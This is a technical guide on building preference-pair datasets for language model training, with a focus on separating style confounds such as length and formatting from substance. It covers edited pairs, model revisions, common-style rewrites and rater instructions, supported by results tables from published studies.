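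A further test is to train a simple classifier to guess the label from countable style features alone. If style is held fixed, it should be right about half the time on pairs it hasn't seen. Kaushik and colleagues ran a similar test on natural language inference, where a network that saw only one of the two sentences could still guess the category 69% of the time. After training on the original and revised data together, it did little better than chance. The classifier should not read the full text, because a capable language model would know that the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon and could guess the label from that.

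Some flaws can't be fixed with a small edit. If an answer misunderstands the question or uses the wrong method from the start, correcting it means writing a new answer. For this reason, the HelpSteer3 team excluded answers that most annotators rated as not helpful. Even when the task was only to reverse the verdict of a film review, 60 of the 2,500 originals never received an acceptable revision.

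The reviewer can catch these cases before editing. If the marked segments cover most of the answer, the collector should set it aside for an ordinary comparison, or start from a good answer to the same prompt and corrupt that one. Answer A is close to this limit. The collector should record which answers were set aside, because edited pairs will otherwise underrepresent the worst answers.

Repairing an omission always adds text, so the chosen version is longer than the rejected one. Deleting something from a good answer to corrupt it has the same effect. Pairs in which the repair deletes text, such as a false or irrelevant passage, can offset this.

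**Inconsistent answers.** If the editor corrects A's opening sentence but leaves in a section on how the Wall's size makes it stand out from the Moon, the chosen answer contradicts itself. The same problem can affect a rejected answer made by adding an error to a correct one. If a true sentence that conflicts with the error is left in, a model can learn to spot contradictions without learning which claim is false.

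Editors can easily miss problems in their own edits because they remember what they meant to change. Someone who hasn't seen the original should read the edited answer with its prompt and say whether it is coherent and whether its main claim is true. For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues had three new workers judge each revised pair and settled disagreements themselves. They discarded about 9% of the data, compared with the 2% of film reviews they had rejected after reading those themselves.

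## Having a model make the edit

A collector can use a language model to edit tens of thousands of answers. But the edits in every pair then share one style, which a model trained on the pairs can learn more easily than the mixed styles of a team of human editors.

### CLAIR: a stronger model revises the answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR) to leave fewer irrelevant differences between the two answers in a pair. It has four steps:

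1. The target model, which the developer wants to train, answers a prompt.
2. A stronger model, the reviser, receives the prompt and the answer and improves the answer with as few changes as it can.
3. Software discards revisions that went wrong.
4. The collector stores the original as rejected and the revision as chosen, without asking anyone to compare them.

The target model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and the reviser was GPT-4 Turbo. The prompt tells the reviser to act as a teacher who has been given a student's answer. The reviser first reasons about what to improve, then makes the answer "clearer, more correct, and more engaging". It must copy every part it doesn't correct and avoid any hint that the text is a revision.

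Of those three goals, only correctness is purely about substance. Engagement is mostly style, and clarity can be either, so the prompt can easily lead to a style difference between the two answers. A collector who wants to hold style fixed should tell the reviser which fault to fix and to keep the tone, length and layout the same.

The team rejected revisions that were in the wrong output format or changed the length too much, which mostly happened when GPT-4 Turbo misunderstood the task. They got 29,000 pairs from 32,000 prompts. Argilla's *CLAIR*, a ready-made version of the revision step, stores the reviser's name and reasoning with each revision, so it is easier to check revisers separately later.

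For comparison, the team built three other datasets from the same prompts. In "on-policy judge", Llama answered each prompt twice and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better answer. "Off-policy judge" used existing judgments of other models' answers. In "stronger preferred", GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer from scratch, which was automatically labeled as preferred over Llama's.

The team measured the similarity between the two answers in each pair in two ways. Jaccard similarity is the share of the two answers' distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) that appear in both. Levenshtein distance is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one answer into the other. The table gives both, along with the best gain on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version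 and 40.5% on the August version.

| Dataset | Jaccard (%) | Levenshtein (characters) | Best gain, June (points) | Best gain, August (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.11 | 1108 | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| On-policy judge | 39.06 | 1258 | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| Off-policy judge | 18.05 | 1203 | 2.70 | 4.80 |
| Stronger preferred | 24.35 | 1607 | 2.45 | 5.05 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that CLAIR has the best contrasts "by a wide margin". That is true against stronger preferred, but not against on-policy judge. Two answers that Llama wrote separately share 39% of their tokens, and an answer and its supposedly minimal revision share only 43%. The revisions also changed more than 1,100 characters on average. (Off-policy judge has a low Levenshtein distance for its Jaccard score because its answers are shorter.)

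### Length and benchmark gains

The paper doesn't give the average lengths of the originals and the revisions, so readers can't tell whether revision generally made answers longer. In the one example it prints, the answer grew from about 140 words to about 170. The user asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two, then as three a few lines later. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the first number, which required changing one digit, but it also added that the restaurants "reflect Paris's iconic status as a culinary capital" and a last sentence calling the example "notably pertinent".

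The paper reports lengths only for the trained models' answers. With DPO, Llama's answers grew by 966 characters after training on CLAIR pairs and by 341 after training on on-policy judge pairs. With APO-zero, a training objective from the same paper that raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, the two increases were similar (520 and 484). Longer revisions would be expected to produce the DPO result, but that result doesn't directly measure the length of the pairs.

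CLAIR's benchmark lead over on-policy judge is also uncertain. Each gain comes from the best of 18 saved versions of the model, which the team picked using the same benchmark. Averaged over all 18, the best CLAIR run gained 2.93 points on the June questions and the best on-policy judge run gained 1.60. On the August questions, the lead in the table is only 0.6 points. With DPO, CLAIR did worse than on-policy judge on the June questions (0.55 against 4.00). On-policy judge also had the better top result on AlpacaEval, where a model compares answers and a formula corrects for length.

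The comparison with the stronger preferred dataset is more convincing. GPT-4 Turbo produced the chosen answer and Llama the rejected one in both datasets, but GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama's answer only in CLAIR. With APO-zero, CLAIR gained 7.65 points in June, while stronger preferred lost 1.70 even at its best. So revising an answer seems to help, at least when the alternative is a new answer from the same strong model. How small the revision should be is still open. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest testing this with several versions of the dataset, each with heavier revisions than the last.

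### People mark the faults and the model rewrites them

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, divided the work between people and a model. Four annotators read demanding questions about documents such as news articles and restaurant reviews. For each question, they saw two answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They highlighted the spans of text they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each span, and then chose the better answer. Highlighting took little extra time. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per answer.

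The same Llama model then repaired the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, and wrote out the whole answer after each repair. The team let it adjust nearby text to keep the answer coherent, but instructed it to keep each edit about as long as the original passage unless the feedback called for something else. They used a check based on Levenshtein distance to find sequences in which one step contained several edits or scattered edits, and had the model redo those sequences.

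This gave 277 sequences with 1,303 steps. Each step is a preference pair in which the version before the repair is rejected and the version after it is chosen. An answer with false claims in three sections yields three pairs.

The edits don't hold style fixed, because annotators can dislike a span for being "too wordy" or having an unsuitable tone, as well as for factual errors or misrepresented sources. A collector could easily fix this by having the model rewrite only the spans marked for problems of substance. The collector would still need to check whether the model follows the length instruction. In the paper's printed example, the model replaced a brief remark about nacho toppings with about 50 words on the same point, while cutting text elsewhere.

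The team compared ways of making pairs by training one model on each kind and having people judge the models' answers two at a time. They turned the judgments into Elo ratings, where only the differences between models' ratings matter. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Amount | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
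| Final rewrites only, no pairs | 277 answers | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 pairs | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edits | 277 pairs | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites (original against final version) | 277 pairs | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, cut to equal number | 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

By these ratings, the model trained on all stepwise edits should beat the one trained on ordinary comparisons about 73% of the time. But the human ratings come from only 263 judgments on 40 prompts, and the 95% interval for the rating gap runs from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to win rates from 51% to 81%.

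A stepwise edit repairs one disliked span, while a full rewrite repairs all of them at once. The gap between all stepwise edits and full rewrites is well within the uncertainty on both scales, so the experiment gives no evidence that smaller edits are better.

The position of the edit may matter more. First edits are just as small as the other steps, but they all repair the earliest disliked span, while the 277 sampled steps come from all parts of the answers. The model judge rated the model trained on first edits 167 points below the one trained on that sample. This fits Joshi and He's finding that models learn too little from edits that are too narrow in kind.

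The comparison baseline also lacked a training stage. The team fine-tuned each model on the final rewrites before training it on edited pairs, but skipped this step for ordinary comparisons because rewrites wouldn't exist in that setting. Fine-tuning alone made little difference to the ratings (1377 against 1383), but it may have made the later training more effective. Training the fine-tuned models on the comparison data would test this.

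CH-Wang and colleagues also did not measure style preference. The judges may have preferred the edited-pair models because their answers were more accurate, or because they were better organized and less wordy, as annotators had asked. The ratings support this kind of feedback as a way to improve answers in general, but they can't show that it keeps style out of the labels.

### Having the model add an error

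A model can also turn a good answer into a bad one. In *VaPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 30,000 pairs about images by keeping the correct answer as the chosen one and having GPT-4o put an error into a copy to make the rejected one. For example, GPT-4o changed "There are four planes visible in the image" to "There are six planes visible in the image".

The team first sorted the questions by task, such as counting, color or spatial position, and wrote a separate editing prompt for each task, because general prompts had often led to irrelevant changes, extra words or a different style. They also kept lists of replacement values GPT-4o had used too often, so that the same wrong color, for example, wouldn't keep appearing. For yes-or-no questions, they used equal numbers of yes and no answers. People then checked 500 pairs and found that 97% met the criteria.

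The edits were much smaller than CLAIR's. The two answers in a pair differed by 6 words on average, compared with 30 to 97 in four earlier image datasets, and by 3 tokens in length, compared with 15 to 27. But according to the published figures, the rejected answer was longer in 79% of pairs, typically by one token. (The shares for longer and shorter add up to 100%, so the 79% may include pairs of equal length.) In the other 21%, the chosen answer was longer by 10 tokens on average, so chosen answers were about one token longer overall. A collector who checked only average length would miss that the rejected answer was usually longer, which might predict the label in most pairs.

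### The reviser's style becomes the confound

If GPT-4 Turbo improves every chosen answer and Llama writes every rejected one, anything GPT-4 Turbo habitually does will predict the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how much. Take any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as bold type. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when the answers don't differ in it, picks the chosen answer with

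accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |share of chosen answers with the feature − share of rejected answers with it|

If 60% of revised answers contain bold type and 30% of the originals do, the classifier is right 65% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower this accuracy. Curci and colleagues derive the formula for answers that two models write independently, but it also holds for edited pairs, because pairs in which both answers have the feature cancel out of the calculation.

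A confound can remain even when the overall gap is zero. Suppose the reviser adds bold type to 30% of mathematics answers and removes it from 30% of travel answers. With equal numbers of each, the average gap is zero, but a model trained on the pairs can distinguish the two topics and learn a separate shortcut for each.

Curci and colleagues tested datasets in which a larger model wrote every chosen answer and a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer. With two Qwen models, the chosen answer was longer in about 82% of the preference pairs, and the median difference was 510 characters. Two pairs of OLMo models had almost no such difference. The team then trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems, using 11 formatting features that did not include length. It scored 83% on one pair of models and 100% on another, where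 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. One of these two was an OLMo pair.

Training on data from fixed pairs of models worked poorly. It lowered one small model's mean score on four benchmarks by an average of 0.14 points, whereas the original dataset, with answers from many models and labels from a judge, raised it by 4.80. The team infers that style was the cause but didn't test this by changing the style features directly.

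An edit copies much of the original, so the gap between the two should be smaller than between two separate answers. Judging by CLAIR's overlap figures, though, it can still be large. The collector can shrink it in several ways.

The target model can revise its own answers, as in the span study, which keeps both versions close to one model's style. But a small model often lacks the knowledge to correct its errors, so a person or a stronger model has to supply the correct fact. Even then, the target model may write differently when it edits than when it answers.

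Another remedy is to use the same reviser for corrections and corruptions. In *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), a language model either repairs an answer's weaknesses or spoils its strengths. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) edits both sides of the pair. A model made an enhanced and a corrupted version of each draft reply to a patient's message, and training with DPO on these pairs gave the best overall results. Signs of editing no longer separate chosen from rejected, but length is likely to separate them better than before, because the enhanced version gains content and the corrupted one loses it.

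Several models can also share the revising. When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, average results improved for three of the four models they trained, but results stayed well below those from the judged data. Using more revisers would reduce the effect of each one's habits, but it wouldn't remove a habit they all share, such as adding a sentence whenever they improve an answer.

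### Checks before accepting an edit

Suppose the original answer is "What a fun thing to be curious about! The Great Wall is visible from the Moon with the naked eye." A reviser produces three candidates. The overlap column gives Jaccard similarity, here counted in words.

| Candidate | Words changed | Overlap | Length | Formatting | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What a fun thing to be curious about! The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon with the naked eye." | 1 | 95% | +5% | Same | Yes |
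| "What a wonderful question! The Great Wall is **not** visible from the Moon with the naked eye. It's a popular myth that has captured imaginations for generations." | 17 | 40% | +35% | Bold added | Yes |
| "What a fun thing to be curious about! The Great Wall is barely visible from the Moon with the naked eye." | 1 | 95% | +5% | Same | No |

The collector should accept only the candidate with "not". The "wonderful question" candidate makes the same correction but also changes the greeting, adds bold type and pads the ending. Its 40% overlap is close to CLAIR's average, although long answers repeat more words, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The "barely" candidate scores perfectly for style but is still false, so measuring similarity can't replace checking the facts.

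**Edit distance.** It works better to mark the faulty passage in advance and count the changes outside it, which should be close to zero, than to set a fixed limit on changed words. A fixed limit would be too strict for an answer with many errors and too loose for an answer with one. The reviser can also write several candidates, as in *RePair* (2026), a method for search systems that keeps the edit most similar to the original. For preference pairs, the collector should discard the false candidates first, because the most similar one often hasn't fixed the error. The collector should also measure similarity by counting changed words, since a measure of meaning could overlook a change of tone.

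A length limit applied to each pair catches failed edits but not a consistent length difference across the dataset. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) drops pairs whose length ratio falls outside 0.6 to 1.5. The "wonderful question" candidate would pass this filter, and so would a dataset in which every chosen answer was 35% longer than the rejected one. The collector therefore also needs to measure the average length difference and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer.

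When the collector labels outputs by how they were built, the longer one can be the "better" one in nearly every pair. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared outputs built to differ in quality, this was true of 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers later generated new outputs that were longer than the excellent ones and asked the original annotators to judge again. Collectors can likewise add pairs in which the worse answer is longer, but the new text may differ in substance as well as length. For this reason, *JudgmentBench* warns that its own calculation can't separate length bias from real quality.

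Software can check formatting by counting the headings, list items, bold words and emojis in both versions. The collector then compares these counts between chosen and rejected answers, as for human edits, and repeats the comparison within each type of prompt.

Some pipelines add a model that judges whether the chosen answer is better, as *Quark Medical Alignment* does. This catches failed edits, but it also brings the judge's style preferences into the data. A judge that favors headings will more readily approve pairs in which the better answer has them, which creates a style confound that the edits didn't have. Asking the judge whether a particular claim is true is safer than asking which answer is better.

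The last check is a blind test of the whole set, to see whether a person can spot the edited answers by their style. The collector takes 200 pairs, half in which the reviser corrected a false answer and half in which it corrupted a true one, and has a person guess which answer in each pair was edited. Because the set includes both kinds of edit, knowing which answer is true doesn't help the guesser. Guessing at random would usually give between 86 and 114 correct guesses. If the guesser gets 130 right, the reviser has left a recognizable trace.

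Such a trace does harm only if it predicts the label. The style-only classifier recommended for human edits can test for this if length is one of its features. Both answers to a prompt must go in the same split, either training or test, so that the classifier can't use an answer it saw in training to guess the label of the other. If people can recognize the edits but the classifier can't predict the labels, the corrections and corruptions are balancing each other, at least on the features it counts. If it can predict them, its largest weights show which patterns to forbid in the revision prompt before generating the edits again.

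## Rewriting both answers into one style

When a model edits only one answer of a pair, the model's writing habits show up in that answer. A common-style rewrite uses the same model to rewrite both answers, so those habits show up in both. The answers keep their differences in substance, and a rater still has to decide which is better.

### From target style to label

The procedure takes four steps:

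1. The collector writes down the target style.
2. A model, the rewriter, puts each answer into that style, using the same prompt and settings for both. It handles them separately, because a rewriter that sees both could carry a fact from one into the other.
3. A checker confirms that each rewrite means the same as its original.
4. Raters compare the two rewrites without seeing the originals.

The target style should be specific enough for two people to agree on whether an answer follows it. For the Great Wall question, it could be:

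- **Length:** at most 60 words, with no minimum.
- **Layout:** one paragraph without headings, lists or bold type.
- **Greetings and compliments:** none.
- **Uncertainty:** "usually" for a claim with exceptions, "probably" for a likely one, "possibly" for an open one, and a plain statement where the original expresses no doubt.

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A | Congratulates the user on knowing a fascinating fact, then explains at length, under several headings, how the Wall's size makes it stand out | "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Its size makes it stand out from that distance." |
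| B | Denies it in one curt sentence | "The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon." |

A is still longer than B, at 19 words to 11, because it gives a reason. The rewriter has to keep that reason, even though it is false, because it is part of A's substance. A length range with a minimum, such as 40 to 60 words, would force the rewriter to pad B or invent a reason for it. The rewriter can cut the compliment because the rewrite still states the claim it endorsed.

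Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, used a rewriter to put research proposals by people and by a model into one format. They instructed it to change only wording and formatting, and to keep details such as examples, remarks in brackets and data sources, perhaps because earlier rewrites had lost them. But they also told it to update any mention of a Claude or LLaMA model to a newer version, which changes the proposal's content. Anyone collecting preference pairs should leave such corrections out of a style prompt.

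For short answers, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) instead gives a model both answers and has it write two texts that are identical except for the answer. The two Great Wall texts would then differ only in the word "not". This matches style more closely than separate rewrites do, but it works only for questions that a single phrase can answer. In the Great Wall example, it would also delete A's reason.

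### Why both answers need rewriting

If the collector rewrites only A because B is already plain, the rewrite may also fix A's typos and change its vocabulary, while B's stay the same. The pair then has a new style difference in place of the old one.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading it can be to compare an original answer with a rewritten one. Its method measures how much a reward model's score depends on one feature of an answer, such as length. A language model asked to change only that feature usually changes other things too, so the difference in score before and after the rewrite can't be attributed to that feature alone.

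In one example, a film review full of typos begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". To test whether starting with a vowel affects the score, the team asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. The new version began "Great to see", but GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing this version with the original would make an opening vowel appear to lower the score by two points. The team then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to restore the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so the zero difference between their scores measures the effect of the vowel alone.

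In symbols, let R(y) be the score of answer y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of it with and without the feature. For an answer that has the feature, the two estimates of its effect are:

single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

double rewrite: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For an answer that lacks the feature, they are:

single rewrite: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

double rewrite: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

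RATE averages the double-rewrite estimate over all answers. Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right effect on average under two assumptions:

- **Direction doesn't matter.** The off-target changes follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter switches the feature. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds an opening vowel as when it removes one.
- **The score is a sum.** One part depends on the feature and on things the rewriter never alters, such as the topic. The other part depends on things it may alter, such as typos.

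Each rewrite's score then contains a term for off-target changes. These terms are equal on average, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would leave the effect of the original's typos in the result, because only the original has them. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient for the method to work, and don't claim that they always hold.

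They tested both estimates by adding typos to film reviews that start with a vowel. An opening vowel should have no effect on the score, however many typos there are. As the share of misspelled words rose, the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Another test measured whether length affects a model that classifies sentiment. Both estimates were close to zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward as they made the positive reviews longer and the negative ones shorter.

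### Using RATE's idea in data collection

RATE was designed to measure reward models, not to prepare training data, but its principle that both texts in a comparison should go through the rewriter also applies here. A collector who rewrites two answers into one style needs only one pass for each, because no feature has to be switched back.

RATE's error cancellation works less well for preference pairs because it relies on averaging over thousands of answers, while each pair has its own label. If the rewriter drops a caveat from one answer, averaging won't correct any resulting error in that pair's label.

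The assumption that errors are equally likely to favor either answer is also doubtful here, because the rewriter cuts A heavily and hardly touches B. Cutting seems more likely to lose caveats, and lengthening more likely to add claims. If one model usually writes longer answers than another, these errors would mostly affect that model's answers. The collector should therefore report the meaning check's results separately for shortened and lengthened answers.

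Double rewriting is directly useful for making style-only pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues made theirs in this way.

### Restyling and a model judge's preference for its own answers

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested common-style rewriting with models as raters. Models that judge answers often favor their own. The team measured this bias as the share of comparisons in which a judge chose its own answer minus the share in which a panel of other strong models chose that answer, so that a judge would not be counted as biased when its answers really were better.

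For 500 prompts, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers of both models in a pair to be attractive or humorous. The team left DeepSeek-V3 off the panel for this experiment. The paper gives these results, in percentage points:

| Judge | Style of both rewrites | Self-preference before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
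| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Self-preference fell substantially for Llama-3.1-8B, by about 58 prompts out of 500. The other three drops were between 4 and 13 prompts and could be chance. Some self-preference remained in every case, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers accounts for part of it.

Their check on meaning was weak. They used a model to turn one system's original and rewritten answers into vectors, plotted them, and found that the two sets overlapped. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" would probably also be close together on the plot, so the overlap can't rule out that rewriting corrected errors or dropped caveats.

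Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that putting both answers in one style can instead increase a judge's preference for its own answer. They used questions with known correct answers about long passages, and looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its competitor's was right. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge choose it less often. But when the judge first paraphrased the competitor's answer into its own style, it chose its own wrong answer more often.

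Mahbub and Feng attribute the result to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once the styles matched. A rater who believes the Great Wall myth would do the same. The paraphrase may also have weakened a correct answer that the judge disagreed with. Mahbub and Feng rewrote only one answer in each pair, and they say the effect of altering both remains unexplored. The result is more a warning about raters' false beliefs than evidence against rewriting both answers into one style.

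These results are weak evidence of how much rewriting would help with human raters, who wrote neither answer and so have no self-preference to remove. But the results make it plausible that rewriting can weaken a preference for style without removing a preference based on belief.

### Evidence from human raters

There seems to be no published machine learning experiment in which people compared the same pairs of answers before and after both were rewritten into one style, although one may exist in another field. There is some reason to expect that the rewrite would change people's preferences, because *Style over Substance?* (2026), which restyles scientific papers for model reviewers, cites evidence that language proficiency and writing style also influence human reviewers.

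The proposal study by Si and colleagues comes closest. After the rewriter had put all the proposals into one style, 79 researchers scored each one separately from 1 to 10, rather than choosing between two. In a small side test, experts who tried to tell the model's proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet the reviewers rated the model's ideas about 0.8 points higher for novelty, so raters can still find differences to judge in restyled texts.

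But no reviewers scored the proposals in their original style, so the study can't show how much the rewriting changed the scores. A collector could run the missing comparison as a pilot, with half the raters judging the original pairs and half judging the rewrites.

### How a rewriter changes the substance

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models changed the meaning even when told to fix only the grammar. One student wrote that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". The revision dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, stating that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have prompted some changes. All three were small, cheap models, and a stronger rewriter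 might change the meaning less often.

On the other hand, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that Reddit posts and scientific papers stayed similar in meaning after three models polished them. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a long text can lose one "perhaps" and remain very similar overall, even though that word may decide which answer is better in a preference pair.

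People who read rewrites closely find changes in content. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), two readers compared 80 rewritten abstracts with the originals and noted, among other things, added interpretation and missing details. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models often remove references when asked to improve a text.

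A rewriter can replace an answer with a different one. In one of the RATE samples, a rewriter told only to make the tone positive turned a reply that asked the user to clarify "task rabbit" into an explanation of what Task Rabbit is. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o often answered questions it should have reworded, so they added an instruction telling it not to.

### Checking that the meaning survived

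The check should cover claims, not wording. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), human raters generally accepted reordered sentences and substituted words but strongly penalized subtle factual changes and unsupported inferences.

A claim list is the simplest tool. Before rewriting starts, a person or model lists everything the original claims or recommends, along with the degree of certainty expressed for each item. Afterwards, a checker marks which items are in the rewrite and notes anything new. The list for A has two items: the Wall is visible from the Moon, and its size is the reason. The rewrite must keep both, even though both are false.

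An entailment check asks whether one text follows from another. The collector has to run it in both directions, as these examples show:

| What the rewriter did | Example | Does the rewrite follow from the original? | Does the original follow from the rewrite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed an error | "visible" becomes "not visible" | No | No |
| Dropped a caveat | "The Wall is long but narrow" becomes "The Wall is long" | Yes | No |
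| Raised the certainty | "usually not visible" becomes "not visible" | No | Yes |
| Lowered the certainty | "will definitely" becomes "can" | Yes | No |
| Added a fact | "The Wall is long" becomes "The Wall is long but narrow" | No | Yes |
| Added empty padding | "People have wondered about this for generations" | Yes | Yes |

In the RATE samples, one original answer stated that foil "will definitely" keep things from heating up in the sun. GPT-4o weakened this to "can" while adjusting the length. A check of only whether the rewrite follows from the original would miss this change.

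In the table, padding counts as free of claims, so it passes in both directions and needs a separate test. The collector can count words and claims before and after the rewrite. If the rewrite has more words but the same claims, it added padding.

Checking each claim in a long answer separately is safer than asking for one verdict on the whole text. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, uses overall scores. Two models rate how consistent in meaning a set of four restyled answers is, from 1 to 10, and a third model decides if they disagree about whether the set passes. The set needs at least a 7 for consistency, which could leave room for one altered claim. It also needs an average of at least 7 for quality. Collectors of preference pairs shouldn't copy the quality rule, because it would discard many of the bad answers that the pairs need.

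Code allows a better check. Mahbub and Feng ran each restyled program on the test cases for the original and discarded the 2% whose output didn't match.

### Planting errors to test the rewriter

A collector can measure how often the rewriter changes the substance by planting known faults in some answers and looking for them afterwards.

| Failure | What to plant | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
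| The rewriter silently fixes an error | A false claim | The claim is still there and still false |
| It drops a caveat | A warning or exception late in a long answer | The caveat is still there and covers the same cases |
| It flattens confidence | Three copies of an answer, with a claim stated plainly, with "probably" and with "possibly" | The three rewrites express different degrees of certainty, in the same order |
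| It pads the shorter answer | A short answer already in the target style | The answer comes back at about the same length, with no new claims |

The false claims should include both famous myths and obscure details, because a rewriter is more likely to correct an often-debunked myth, such as the Great Wall claim. If it corrects A, both rewrites deny that the Wall is visible, and the rater has to choose on other grounds.

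If the rewriter corrects 10 of 200 planted errors, its true correction rate is probably between 3% and 9%. A 5% rate has little effect on the labels. With the values used earlier for the Great Wall pair, the false answer would win about 28% of the time instead of 27%. The corrections would matter more if they were concentrated in one topic or in one model's answers.

The collector should also test the checker by deleting a "not" or a caveat from some good rewrites and counting how many of these errors the checker finds. Without this test, a report of no errors could mean either that the rewriter made none or that the checker missed them.

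When a rewrite fails, the rewriter can try again. If repeated attempts fail, the collector should drop the pair and record why, since heavily hedged answers may fail most often.

### Training on the rewrites or the originals

The collector ends up with two original answers, two rewrites and one preference label. The collector can keep the label with the rewritten pair or transfer it to the original pair.

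If the rewritten pair becomes the training data, the chosen answer is the plain denial and the rejected answer is the plain false claim. The styles match, and the label applies to the texts that the raters saw. If the rewriter had mistakenly corrected A, the pair would contain two true answers and the model would learn little about the Great Wall from it, but training wouldn't reward a falsehood. The drawback is that every training answer has the rewriter's plain style, so the model is trained on a narrower range of texts than it will handle in use.

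Applying the label to the original answers keeps them as the models wrote them, but restores the style difference. In the Great Wall pair, the chosen answer is now curt and the rejected one is long and warm. As with instructions to discount style, a model can still learn style as a shortcut, so the collector would have to balance the dataset, for example by including enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

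This choice also makes the meaning check more important. If the rewriter had corrected A, raters would have seen two true answers and picked more or less at random, so about half the time the label would mark the false original as chosen.

Rewriting can also remove a format the user requested. If only one answer includes the table the user asked for and the rewriter turns it into a paragraph, the raters can't see that this answer followed the request. The target style should therefore make an exception for any format the user asked for or needs, whether the collector trains on the original pair or the rewritten one.

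Collectors should keep both original answers and both rewrites. They can then train one model on the rewritten pairs and another on the original pairs, using the same labels, and test which model works better.

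## Writing instructions that tell raters to discount tone and length

An instruction to discount tone and length is meant to change how raters weigh the answers, without changing the answers themselves. Even a willing rater can follow it only in cases where its wording makes clear what to do.

### Six forms of instruction

The simplest instruction is a request to ignore a feature. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, put one in a prompt for a model judge: "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." To obey it, a rater has to imagine both answers at the same length and compare those. The instruction doesn't cover what to do when an answer is longer because it contains more. The same prompt lists depth and level of detail as factors to consider, and these usually make an answer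 longer.

With a ranked list of criteria, the rater compares the answers on the top criterion and moves down the list only if they tie. Raters may disagree about what counts as a tie. One may choose an answer for a slightly more exact date, while another treats the dates as equal and moves to the next criterion. If the list includes style, a strict ranking gives style no influence when the answers differ in substance, but lets it decide the label whenever dq in the earlier formula is 0. A rater who followed the list perfectly would therefore pick the more attractive answer in every pair that differs only in style.

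A tie-break rule such as "prefer the shorter answer" is easy to apply once a rater has found a tie, but raters differ widely in what they call a tie. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), three senior scholars compared two closely related models on the same 150 prompts and could mark a tie when the differences were minor or stylistic. One marked a tie in 50% of the comparisons, another in 38% and the third in 21%. Preferring the shorter answer also introduces a style preference for brevity, because the shorter answer wins every tie.

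To penalize padding, a rater must find text that the answer could lose without harm. Whether a sentence is padding depends on the reader, since some users would enjoy a line on how the Great Wall myth began and others would skip it.

Requiring a written reason makes raters name the difference that decided their choice. Lv and colleagues give a sample reason in which one report covers two more of the requested sub-questions and the other contradicts itself on the timeline. A reviewer can check both points against the reports. Reasons like "more detailed" and "better written" are harder to check because they could refer to either substance or style. Even with this requirement, raters can choose by feel and think of an acceptable reason afterwards.

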